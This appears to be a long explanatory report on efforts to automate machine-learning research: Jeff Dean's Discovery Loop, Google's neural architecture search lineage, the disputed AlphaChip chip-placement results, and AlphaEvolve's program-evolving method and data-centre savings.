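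A held-out test becomes less reliable the more it is used to choose between changes. If a loop checks 1,000 changes against the same test and keeps the best, that change may have scored well by luck or by exploiting the test's quirks. A company that runs thousands of experiments will need new tests regularly, and people or software outside the loop should probably decide when to use them.

Dean also wants Discovery Loop to automate evaluation. According to 刘, he suggested in an August talk at Stanford that choosing training data, designing evaluations and improving training methods could each become its own loop, and that the company could then connect them. Judging the evaluation loop by the other loops' reported progress would favour easy tests.

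Fast evaluators carry a similar risk. Dean told the Y Combinator audience about a chemistry simulation that used to run overnight. A neural network that approximates it is 300,000 times faster, so screening ten million molecules takes about as long as lunch instead of six months. But if the network wrongly gives a few hundred of those molecules excellent scores, they will rank at the top of the list, and rerunning the network will repeat the errors. Chemists would need to check the top candidates with the slower simulation, and eventually with a real experiment.

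Some changes also work only on small models. Dean said that in developing Gemini, researchers ran many small experiments and put the successful ideas into the next large model. An automated loop would similarly have to test successful changes on larger and larger models. It would also have to test them together, because two changes that each cut the error by 0.2% may cut it by only 0.2% combined if both fix the same problem.

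These larger tests could take most of the budget. At $3 per chip-hour, the 1,000 small runs in the example would cost $24,000, and the reruns would cost less than $3,000. One larger test on 1,000 chips for ten days would cost $720,000.

### From a week to an hour

In August, Dean said he hoped to run thousands of experiments at once and cut the time for each round from a week to an hour, which he thought could make research faster by orders of magnitude. A project that needed 50 rounds, each building on the last, would then take about two days instead of a year.

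Automation can remove the waiting between experiments. Dean gave the example of an experiment that ends at two in the morning, with no one to look at the result until a researcher arrives at eight. An agent could study it immediately and start the next run. But if three days of the week-long round are computing time, removing all the other delays makes the work only 2.3 times as fast. Going from a week to an hour requires experiments that take less than an hour to run.

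Dean acknowledged this limit in November. He said training, storing data and analysing results all take time no matter how much a company automates, and that endless acceleration through recursive self-improvement is unrealistic.

When experiments run in parallel, the system cannot use the results of one to design another, so 50 rounds of 20 experiments may be more informative than a single round of 1,000. A large batch is most useful when researchers have many unrelated ideas to check, or when each run takes so long that they have time for only a few rounds.

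### The part left to people

Radical Ventures writes that the planned system will run the whole loop "without human intervention". Dean describes a larger role for people. At Y Combinator, he said that the skill that would stay scarce was judging which problems to solve, and that models might not be good at it. In November, he said that Discovery Loop's long-term aim was to make experts in a field 20 to 50 times as productive, which assumes that there will still be experts. The two accounts are compatible if people choose the goals and the agents then work unattended for hours or days.

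Even unlimited experimenting might not produce the deepest new ideas. 刘 contrasts Dean's plan with *LLMs can't jump*, a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Zahavy argues that language models are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at drawing conclusions from known principles, but cannot yet invent a new framework to explain limited evidence. His example is general relativity, which Einstein reached by changing the assumptions physicists started from, not by having much more data than they did.

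Li, one of Discovery Loop's investors, raised a similar concern with Dean on stage in November. She asked whether a method based on running and scoring experiments would push AI towards experimental science and away from theory. Dean replied that an automated system could also propose theories to fit its data, then look for simpler ones that explain more.

That is possible, but it needs an evaluator for theories. A computer can score how well a theory fits existing measurements and how short its equations are. It is much harder to score whether a new way of describing a problem will prove fruitful, especially when the experiments that could test it don't exist yet. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but astronomers didn't confirm its prediction that the sun bends starlight until 1919. Zahavy's argument doesn't rule out AI ever doing such work. It also matters little for the company's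 first task, since much progress in machine learning comes from trying sensible changes and keeping those that help.

### The figures from December

On 2 December, 119 days after the launch, Dean wrote that the company had run "more than 5,000 automated improvement loops", in which agents worked on its models, its infrastructure and problems related to its future plans. That is an average of about 42 loops a day, or roughly one per current staff member.

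Dean did not define a loop. If a loop is a single experiment, 42 a day is far below the thousands that the company has promised to run at once. If each loop contains 100 experiments, 5,000 loops would contain half a million. In November, he said that about 20 automated improvement loops were running. If 20 had been running at all times since the launch, the 5,000 completed loops would have lasted an average of about 11 hours each. That is long enough for dozens of short experiments, but he may have been counting different things each time.

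The number also doesn't measure results. A loop that tested 1,000 useless changes would add as much to the total as one that found a large improvement. More informative figures would be how many changes still helped in fresh runs and held-out tests, or how much less computing the company now needs to train a model of a given quality. The 5,000 loops do show that the system works well enough to run regularly, which is an achievement for a company this young.

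Dean also claims that the company is "at least 10x as productive per person" as anything its team has seen elsewhere. He cites "various metrics" without naming any or saying who the comparison is with. The result depends heavily on the metric. Counting experiments per person would favour any company whose agents start experiments automatically, whether or not the experiments are useful. Counting lines of code has the same problem, since agents can write a lot of unnecessary code.

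Even a good measure of productivity would not show whether the automated loops caused the gains. Discovery Loop chose its staff from thousands of applicants, and it has no old products to maintain. Even without the loops, the same 43 people might have been several times as productive as the average employee of a large company. The company could isolate the effect of the loops by giving similar tasks to comparable staff with and without them and comparing the improvements that held up, but it has published no such test.

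The claim could still be accurate. Small teams of excellent engineers with modern agents can do a lot quickly, and Dean has managed enough researchers to have a sense of what is normal. But he was announcing a funding round and recruiting staff, so readers have reason to want the figures behind the claim. He described the company's progress more cautiously, saying "It's early, but we're starting to close the loop."

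### Products and customers

Discovery Loop has not announced a product, a price or a launch date. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* cites the news site TechCrunch as saying that Dean revealed little about what the company intends to sell. Dean did not name the companies seeing its early results or describe the results, and the announcement does not indicate that any of them has paid or is using the system.

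The company could sell access to its system, carry out research for a fee, or keep its discoveries and license them. Buying access would probably suit customers who already have a good evaluator, much as Tinker's users write the code that scores their models' answers. A customer without an evaluator would need Discovery Loop's help to design one, which is slower and more expensive. Licensing would take longest to bring in money if the discoveries were medicines or materials, because other companies would first have to test and manufacture them.

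For now, the company can benefit from its own improvements without selling anything. If it rented 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, a method that did the same research with 10% less computing would save it about $26 million a year. But that saving wouldn't show what another company would pay for the method, which may not work as well with that company's chips, software and models.

Faster software would be among the easiest early results for outsiders to check. A company could run the old and new versions on its own machines, confirm that they give the same answers, and compare what they cost to run.

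## Neural architecture search: automating model design at Google

Discovery Loop's founders have tried to automate part of machine-learning research before. The company lists neural architecture search among their credentials. In this method, software proposes designs for neural networks, trains them and uses their scores to propose better ones. Le started the best-known line of this work at Google Brain in 2016 with Barret Zoph, who later became chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab. Dean contributed to a later version.

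A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, what each one computes and which layers feed into which. In 2016 researchers mostly chose architectures through experience and trial and error.

### The 2016 search

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They searched among convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across an image to detect patterns such as edges.

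A separate network, the controller, wrote each design as a list of choices. For every layer, it picked a filter height and a filter width, each 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, one of four numbers of filters, and which earlier layers would supply its input. The software built each design, trained it on 45,000 photographs and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The controller's reward was this accuracy cubed, which widens the gaps between good designs. For example, accuracies of 93% and 94% become rewards of 0.804 and 0.831.

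The software then changed the controller's parameters in proportion to:

(reward − average of earlier scores) × gradient of log(probability of the choices made)

The gradient gives the direction that makes a design's choices more likely. The rule made designs that beat the average more likely and those that fell short less likely. It didn't identify which choices helped, so every choice in a successful design became more likely, and it took many designs to separate the useful choices from the ones that happened to accompany them.

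The search trained 12,800 networks in all, 800 at a time on 800 chips, using a method for distributed training that Dean, Le and others had published in 2012. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, the work took three to four weeks, which comes to between 400,000 and 540,000 chip-hours.

The best network from the search misclassified 3.65% of the test photographs, against 3.74% for a comparable human design and 3.46% for another human design. The result was impressive for a first attempt, but it was the joint work of the software and the researchers. The controller's own design had an error of 4.47%, which Zoph and Le lowered to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer. They had also decided where the network would shrink the image.

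### Cheaper searches and a strong baseline

Zoph and Vasudevan (2017) next narrowed the search in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*. Their software designed only a small block, which people then stacked to build a full network. A block found on the CIFAR-10 image collection also worked on the much larger ImageNet, where the resulting network was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best human design and needed 28% less computation.

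That search still used 450 chips for three to four days, mostly to train networks whose parameters the software then threw away. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan, Le, Dean and colleagues, 2018) describes a search method, called ENAS, that avoided this waste by treating every design as a path through one big network. All the designs shared that network's parameters, so none had to be trained from scratch. The ENAS search took less than 16 hours on one chip and reached an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, close to the 2.65% of the 2017 method.

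The controller's contribution was less clear. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) pointed out that earlier comparisons had tried very few random designs. On one language test, one paper had tried only one and another had tried eight. Li and Talwalkar trained several hundred random designs briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process. This gave an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than ENAS.

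On the language test, random search scored 56.4 and ENAS 56.3. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of plausible next words the model has narrowed the text down to, so lower is better. A newer method, DARTS, scored 55.7. Li and Talwalkar got 55.5 with a version of random search that shared parameters, but 56.5 when they repeated that search from new random starting values. Differences of this size could be luck. A hand-designed model scored 54.4, better than all of them. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers on new search methods and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

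Zoph and Le's controller had clearly beaten random search in their own 2016 comparison. The two findings are compatible because researchers had since improved the search space, the set of designs a search can choose from. Random search works well in a space that people have filled with good designs.

### AutoML-Zero and Lion

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), including Le, identified the same problem and tried to remove the human help. They gave the software 65 operations from roughly high-school mathematics and had it write whole learning algorithms, starting from empty programs. In each cycle, the software copied the best program in a small random sample, altered the copy and discarded the oldest program in the population.

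Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship in a narrowed search space, only about one random program in ten million did as well as the standard method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that task, and random search found nothing on harder ones. In one experiment, where the researchers allowed only the operations that a simple neural network needs, evolution reinvented backpropagation, the usual way of working out how to adjust each parameter in a network.

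With the full list of operations, AutoML-Zero's best evolved program distinguished between two CIFAR-10 classes with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a simple hand-designed network. The 2016 search had produced a network that was 96% accurate on all ten classes. Starting from almost nothing reduced human bias in AutoML-Zero, but it also gave up decades of human progress. For example, its programs had no practical way to express convolution, which the 2016 search had from the start.

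Lion, the most useful product of this line of work, is an optimizer, a rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Chen, Liang and colleagues, again with Le, presented it in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). As a compromise, they searched only for an optimizer and started from AdamW, the standard human-designed one. They did not start from random programs because the best of two million had been much worse than AdamW. The search used about 3,000 chip-days.

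For each parameter, Lion mixes the latest gradient with a running average of earlier ones and keeps only the sign:

change = −learning rate × sign(0.9 × running average + 0.1 × latest gradient)

Lion moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down, apart from a standard term that shrinks the parameters slightly. It stores one running average per parameter where AdamW stores two, so it needs less memory. Lion raised the accuracy of one image model on ImageNet from 75.5% to 77.4%, and Google adopted it in its system for predicting clicks on search ads.

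Researchers still had to simplify the program that the search produced, removing an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that did nothing useful. They also retested promising rules on larger and larger models, to guard against rules that worked only on the small test models, where a trial took 20 minutes on one chip. In about half of 50 searches, scores on a task some 500 times larger soon began to fall while the small-scale scores kept rising.

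Lion's advantage faded on large language models, where it would now matter most. On models with up to 7.5 billion parameters and a very large body of text, Chen and colleagues found no difference in perplexity between Lion and an established optimizer. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers for language models, praises Lion as compact and easy to analyse, but warns that rules discovered on small tasks need especially careful testing at full scale.

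### The energy dispute

In 2019 Le and two colleagues used an evolutionary search to improve the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which people at Google had designed in 2017. The result, the Evolved Transformer, raised the best translation score by 0.1 points, to 29.7, and became the best-known example of wasteful AI research. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that the search had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel.

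Their estimate began with the search's reported 979 million training steps, equivalent to 3,263 training runs of 300,000 steps each. The total matches 84 hours per run on eight chips, which is how long a large transformer took to train.

But *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) explained that the search had mostly trained small models. It put the emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than the original estimate. The misunderstanding about model size had made that estimate 18.7 times too high, and Google's more efficient chips and data centres account for the rest of the difference. The search had used 200 chips for just under a week.

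Dean helped write this reply, as did Le and the two other creators of the Evolved Transformer, who were defending their own work. But they also had the records, and their correction is convincing. Strubell and colleagues had made a reasonable guess about something the original paper left unclear.

Patterson and colleagues also argued that the search had prevented more emissions than it caused. They calculated that using the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot Google announced in 2020, saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions in training, 15 times what the search had emitted. This argument is weaker, because most searches don't produce a design that a large project adopts. A fair account would also include the unsuccessful searches, and Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers rarely report all the resources used to develop a model.

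### What became of the designs

Several other designs were used in practice. EfficientNet, a family of image models that Le helped develop with architecture search, was popular for years, and by 2021 programmers had made more than 4,000 copies of the code for it and a related model. Zoph and Le's network cell for language became part of Google's TensorFlow software. But large language models still use modestly changed versions of the transformer, which people designed.

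One reason is that improvements to the transformer tend to disappear when other people test them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) compared many proposed changes under the same conditions and found that most made no meaningful difference. Most of the changes that did help were either minor or developed in the same codebase the study used.

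*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer changes and larger models. It compared 19 altered transformers with a standard one, each with about 1.2 billion parameters. Only two were clearly better after correcting for the number of comparisons. One of the two failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The other raised the average score on 12 tests by 0.9 percentage points at 1.2 billion parameters.

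One of the 19 changes came from Primer, a later automated search that Le worked on. It squares the output of a common function inside the network. It raised the average by 0.5 points, too little to rule out luck. Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every version, so some changes might do better with different settings. But a company choosing a design for an expensive training run can't easily tune the settings for every candidate either, so the standard transformer is the safe choice. Chips and software suit it well, and a larger training budget is usually a more reliable way to improve a model than a new architecture.

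### What the search could not express

A more basic limit is that a search can find only designs within its search space. Zoph and Le's search for a language model covered about 60 million billion designs, but all of them were recurrent cells, components that read text one word at a time. No amount of computing would have let it find the transformer, which replaced recurrence with attention, a method that lets a model draw directly on any earlier word.

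An automated search can find combinations that people would miss, but only from the options that people give it. Zoph and Le's controller, for example, used a form of attention to choose which layers to connect, but it could not include attention in the models it designed.

Language models that write code remove much of this restriction, because they can put attention, convolution or something new into a program without anyone listing it first. But people still usually decide what problem the program should solve and how to score it.

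*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested how much these decisions matter. It studied systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them, of which AlphaEvolve is the best known. It compared an open-source system of this kind with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each problem. The first method, which asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best, matched or beat the elaborate system on four problems. The second, which shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, did so on six. The elaborate system had only one run per problem, so the exact counts may be partly luck, but the result closely resembles Li and Talwalkar's.

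Changing the problem helped more than changing the search. On one problem, where lower is better, all the methods improved the known bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to let the programs search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. Expert advice also helped the elaborate system on a different problem, packing circles into a square. The system matched its best published result in three out of three runs with the advice in its instructions, and in one without it.

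These experiments used Gemini 2.5 models, which are well behind those of December 2026, and a stronger model might rewrite such a problem without help. In mathematics, a proof can show that an answer to the rewritten problem also answers the original, but machine-learning research seldom allows that kind of check. If an agent replaces the small test model with one it considers more informative, the researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether the agent was right.

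## AlphaChip: automated chip layout and the dispute over its results

Hardware design is one of the fields Discovery Loop wants to enter first, and the company lists AlphaChip, Google's system for arranging the parts of a computer chip, among its founders' achievements. Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie led the work, and Dean and Le were among their co-authors. Chip layout has the "measurable outcomes" that Discovery Loop says its approach needs, since engineers can measure a chip's wiring, speed and power use. But experts have argued for years about whether AlphaChip beats older methods.

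### How AlphaChip places components

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks and lay out each separately. A block can contain a few hundred large components called macros, which are mostly memory, and millions of tiny logic gates called standard cells. Badly placed macros make the wires longer, which slows signals and wastes power. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) reports that there are more than 10^2,500 ways to arrange 1,000 groups of components on a grid with 1,000 positions. Commercial software takes up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout.

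AlphaChip places the macros one at a time. A neural network, the policy, takes in the list of connections and the positions of the macros already on the grid, and gives each permitted grid cell a probability for the next macro. After the last macro, a simpler program arranges the standard cells in clusters, treating the connections as springs that pull the clusters together. Only then does the policy get a score:

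reward = −wire length − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

The software estimates the wire length of each connection by drawing the smallest rectangle around the points it joins and adding the rectangle's width and height. If the points are at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 6), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8. Congestion reflects how many wires need the same space, and density reflects how tightly the components are packed.

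This score is a proxy, a quick substitute for the measurements that engineers care about. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) explain in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the policy needs hundreds of thousands of scored layouts, so each score should ideally take a few milliseconds. They add that the proxy must correlate positively with the true results, a condition that later became central to the dispute.

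As in Zoph and Le's architecture search, a good final score makes all the choices that led to it more likely. AlphaChip can also reuse what it learned on earlier chips. For the 2021 paper, Google first trained the policy on 20 blocks for 48 hours, a step called pre-training, and then trained it for up to six hours on the block it had to lay out.

### The results from Google's own chips

The 2021 *Nature* paper compared AlphaChip with human engineers on five blocks of a TPU, Google's AI chip. A signal that arrives too late for the chip's clock limits the chip's speed. The table shows how late the slowest signal was and the total lateness of all late signals. Lower is better throughout.

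| Block | Wire length, human / AlphaChip (metres) | Worst delay, human / AlphaChip (picoseconds) | Total delay, human / AlphaChip (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1 / 51.3 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 |
| 2 | 62.9 / 59.1 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170.0 |
| 3 | 20.7 / 20.8 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 |
| 4 | 29.2 / 28.5 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 |
| 5 | 38.0 / 36.6 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141.0 |

AlphaChip's layouts had a smaller worst delay than the human ones on all five blocks and used less wire on three, but their total delay was larger on three. The paper's claim that its layouts were "superior or comparable" to human ones on every key measure was therefore generous. RePlAce, an academic placement program, used less wire than AlphaChip on three blocks but had a larger worst delay on all five.

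The paper also reported that AlphaChip needed under six hours for work that took people months. That figure excludes 48 hours of pre-training, though a company can reuse the pre-trained model for many blocks. The paper did not report how long the engineers had spent on each of the five blocks, so readers could not check how much time AlphaChip had saved.

Google later used AlphaChip in its products. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. Google's Axion processor has seven more, and the chip company MediaTek has said it extended the method for its own designs.

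### From an internal quarrel to *Nature*'s review

The dispute began inside Google. A second team wrote a paper arguing that AlphaChip performed worse than simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing makes small random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that improves the layout and some that make it worse, which helps it escape dead ends. Google refused to publish the paper, and in 2022 it fired a researcher who had alleged fraud. The researcher then sued the company. Goldie and colleagues quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that the researcher suspected fraud but admitted having no evidence.

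*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), from the University of California, San Diego, was the first detailed outside test of AlphaChip. It rebuilt the missing parts of Google's published code and compared AlphaChip with other methods on six test cases. Simulated annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in five cases, while AlphaChip had the smaller total delay in four. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the larger designs.

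Igor Markov, a specialist in chip placement, drew on this study and the second Google team's paper for a much harsher critique, *The False Dawn* (2023). He argued that errors had substantially undermined the integrity of the *Nature* paper. In September 2023 *Nature* added a note warning that the performance claims were in question. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by the original team.

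Goldie and colleagues say the review vindicated them, and quote a letter in which a *Nature* editor wrote that there was "little that actually needs correcting". *Nature* was deciding whether to correct or withdraw the paper, not whether AlphaChip is the best method available. Markov published an updated critique, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, in November 2024, and *That Chip Has Sailed* appeared the same month.

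Most of the people involved had something at stake. Dean and his co-authors were defending their own work. Andrew Kahng, the senior author of the San Diego study, had helped create RePlAce, one of the methods they said AlphaChip beat. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he did not disclose in the critique that he had co-written the unpublished Google paper.

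### Pre-training and computing power

The San Diego team had trained AlphaChip from scratch on each test case. Goldie and colleagues compared this to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. On Ariane, a public processor design, they found that a policy without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one reached in six. Markov replied that Google had not released a pre-trained model and that Google's own instructions said pre-training was unnecessary.

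Google released a pre-trained model in 2024, and Cheng and colleagues have since tested it in an updated study that covers work up to November 2025. Pre-training helped a lot on some larger designs. It reduced the wire length by 22% on one version of a processor called BlackParrot. On a design with 532 macros, the pre-trained model produced a usable layout, while training from scratch failed. But on Ariane, training from scratch took about as long as starting from the pre-trained model.

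The missing pre-training was a real flaw in the first study, but correcting it did not make AlphaChip the clear winner. Annealing had the better proxy score in six of nine test cases, while AlphaChip had the smaller total delay in six. Human layouts had a smaller total delay than the pre-trained model's in all six cases that used newer manufacturing technology.

Google's engineers may still get more from pre-training than outsiders do. The Decoder reports that Google recommends pre-training on a company's own blocks, and Google has many similar blocks because it designs a new TPU every year or two. The San Diego team tried pre-training on altered copies of its test designs, but this worked less well than Google's model.

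Goldie and colleagues also objected that the first study had used too little computing power. It ran 26 programs to generate practice layouts, compared with 512 for the *Nature* paper, and used half as many graphics chips. The update used more computing power and trained for twice as many rounds, but still fell short of Google's set-up, so AlphaChip might do better at full scale.

More computing would also make AlphaChip more expensive, and it was already slow. On one large design, AlphaChip took 113 hours with eight graphics chips and 576 processor threads. A commercial program from Cadence took about an hour on eight threads, and its layout had less wire and a smaller total delay.

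Another objection was that the test designs used old manufacturing technology, with nominal feature sizes of 45 and 12 nanometres, while Google's chips were below 7. The update added designs at 7 nanometres and reached the same overall conclusion. This mostly answers the objection, although some of the new designs relied on an academic design kit rather than a real factory's rules.

### Starting positions

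AlphaChip groups the standard cells into clusters before it places anything. The San Diego team discovered that Google's code formed these clusters using positions from commercial layout software, a detail missing from the *Nature* paper. When the team replaced those positions with useless ones, AlphaChip's layouts were worse, while the commercial positions gave 7% to 10% shorter wires. Critics suspected that AlphaChip's success depended partly on the commercial software it was meant to outperform.

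Goldie and colleagues replied that the test had produced absurd clusters by piling every component on one spot. When they skipped the step entirely on one TPU block, wire length fell by about 1% and total delay rose by 5%. The San Diego team repeated its own test with the newer code and no longer found a benefit from the commercial positions. That settles the practical question in Google's favour, but the *Nature* paper should still have described the step.

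### What AlphaChip had to beat

Markov argues that the *Nature* paper made AlphaChip look good by comparing it with weak versions of older methods. The paper's annealing program could swap and shift macros but lacked other useful moves, and the paper ran RePlAce on clusters of cells, although RePlAce works best on individual cells. The San Diego team tested AlphaChip, annealing and RePlAce on 17 public designs from 2004. On every design, RePlAce had the best proxy score and AlphaChip had the worst.

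Goldie and colleagues say they gave Google's reviewers short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the second team's stronger annealing program. They also describe a May 2020 study in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties.

The blind study is good evidence for AlphaChip because the engineers compared final measurements rather than the proxy. But software licences forbid Google from publishing the comparison, so outsiders know only the totals. Goldie and colleagues also call it unfair to compare AlphaChip with commercial software released years later. The San Diego team tested this objection by running three successive versions of Cadence's program on one design and got very similar results. The criticism of the baselines therefore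 holds for public designs, but AlphaChip may well have been the best choice for Google's own blocks in 2020.

### Data that others cannot see

Nobody outside Google can repeat the main experiment in the *Nature* paper, because the TPU blocks are trade secrets. Google has published its code, and a second group of its engineers reproduced the results before the release. However, the San Diego team found that the code differs from the paper. For instance, the paper gives congestion and density weights of 0.01, while the code used 0.5 and 1. As of November 2025, the team knew of no successful published reproduction by outsiders. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked Google for results on public test designs but received none.

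Secrecy also weakened the other side's evidence. Goldie and colleagues asked the San Diego team more than ten times for the exact files behind some of its results but did not get them. Other test cases relied on a manufacturer's confidential technology. The newer designs are easier to share, but they cannot show how AlphaChip performs on a TPU.

Without open data, the best evidence for AlphaChip is Google's continued use of it. Markov suggests that Google may have used inferior layouts in unimportant parts of its chips to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multibillion-dollar project, and say that its engineers took a long time to trust the method. Their argument is persuasive, especially since each new TPU generation used more of the layouts. But it shows only that the layouts were good enough for Google, not that annealing or a commercial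 program would have done worse.

### Whether the proxy measures the right thing

Even a fair comparison of proxy scores is of little use unless better scores lead to better chips. To test whether they do, the San Diego team ran 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, all with good proxy scores, through the rest of the design process and calculated the rank correlation between the proxy score and the final measurement. A correlation of 1 means that both put the layouts in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

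The proxy score's correlation was 0.40 with wire length, 0.32 with power and 0.09 with total delay. Of any two layouts, the one with the better proxy score would have shorter wires about 70% of the time, but less total delay only about 55% of the time.

Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar test in the first study because it left out layouts with poor proxy scores. Leaving them out does lower a correlation, just as height predicts success less well among professional basketball players than among the general public. They also noted that language models learn from an imperfect proxy, predicting the next word, and still become useful. Both points are fair, and the proxy can probably separate terrible layouts from decent ones. But a long search mostly involves choosing between decent layouts, and among those the proxy is a poor predictor of speed.

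Random variation between training runs makes this worse. In nine training runs on Ariane, the proxy scores stayed within about 3% of one another, while the total delay ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. The *Nature* paper's table has only one AlphaChip layout for each of five blocks, so some of the differences in delay could be due to chance.

Another approach is to learn the score from experts' finished layouts instead of writing a formula. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) favours this because layout quality also depends on factors such as power delivery, which AlphaChip's proxy leaves out. But such a score may penalise an unusual layout even if it is better than the experts'.

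A measurable outcome therefore did not settle the dispute. Anyone could measure the wire in a finished layout, but experts disagreed about whether the proxy led to faster chips, how strong the rival methods should be and which designs made a fair test. Discovery Loop will face the same choices whenever the true measurement takes too long to use in its loop.

### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google in 2022 and founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025, with Goldie as chief executive. The company aims to automate much more than the placement of macros. Sequoia Capital's *Ricursive Intelligence* describes a "designless" model in which customers would choose trade-offs, such as speed against power use, and receive a design ready to manufacture. Radical Ventures' *Ricursive Intelligence* says the goal is to cut design time from years to weeks.

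Sequoia first invested $35 million in Ricursive at a valuation of $750 million, according to DEJAN's *Ricursive*. By early 2026 the valuation had risen to $4 billion, according to a TechCrunch story relayed in TrustMeBro's *How Ricursive Intelligence raised $335M at a $4B valuation* (2026). The article attributes the investors' interest to the founders' fame. Radical backs both Ricursive and Discovery Loop, so two of its companies could end up competing in hardware design.

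Designing a whole chip requires more proxies than placing macros does, because manufacturing a chip for the final test takes months and costs millions of dollars. But if Ricursive sells to other companies, they could provide the independent comparisons that AlphaChip lacked. A chip company can give the same specification to Ricursive and to its own engineers, run both designs through the same software, and compare their speed and power use.

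## AlphaEvolve and tests of AI as a machine-learning researcher

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published AlphaEvolve, the system closest to the one Discovery Loop describes. It rewrites computer programs, so it can attempt any problem where one program can produce an answer and another can score it (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Neural architecture search, by contrast, could only choose from options people had listed, and AlphaChip could only arrange components on a grid. None of Discovery Loop's founders is among the AlphaEvolve paper's 18 authors.

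### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

The user supplies a program that runs, however badly, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes one program from its store to improve, and several others as examples.
2. It shows these programs and their scores to a language model and asks for edits.
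3. It applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program.
4. It puts the new program back in the store with its score.

AlphaEvolve mostly returns to the programs that scored best but also keeps different kinds of program, so that the search doesn't get stuck on variations of one idea. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one that produced many suggestions and a stronger one that produced fewer, better ones. It ran easy tests on new programs first, then ran more demanding tests only on those that did well.

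FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system of this kind, rewrote a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from its model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of suggestions. Having fewer programs to score makes it practical to use as much as 100 hours of computing on each one, which is enough to train a small AI model.

### Savings in Google's data centres

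A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half its processors are idle. To reduce this waste, AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, using a simulator and records of past work. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would take, and m the fraction of its free memory. The rule it found is:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

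The scheduler gives priority to machines with higher scores. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favours machines on which a job would take equal shares of the free processors and free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free scores −3. One with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free scores −5.8, because the job would take half its free processors but leave 90% of its free memory unused.

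Google now uses the rule in all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google is the only source for this figure, but it measured the gain on real machines, and the result matched the simulator's prediction. AlphaChip's proxy score was a much less reliable predictor.

AlphaEvolve also sped up Gemini's training. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are big grids of numbers. A small program called a kernel divides each multiplication into tiles that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the tile sizes, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time on real TPUs. Google used half of the matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half for testing. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took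 days instead of the months engineers had needed for such work.

These two numbers imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the training time. That is the most that speeding it up could have saved, so a company that wants large savings has to improve many parts of its software.

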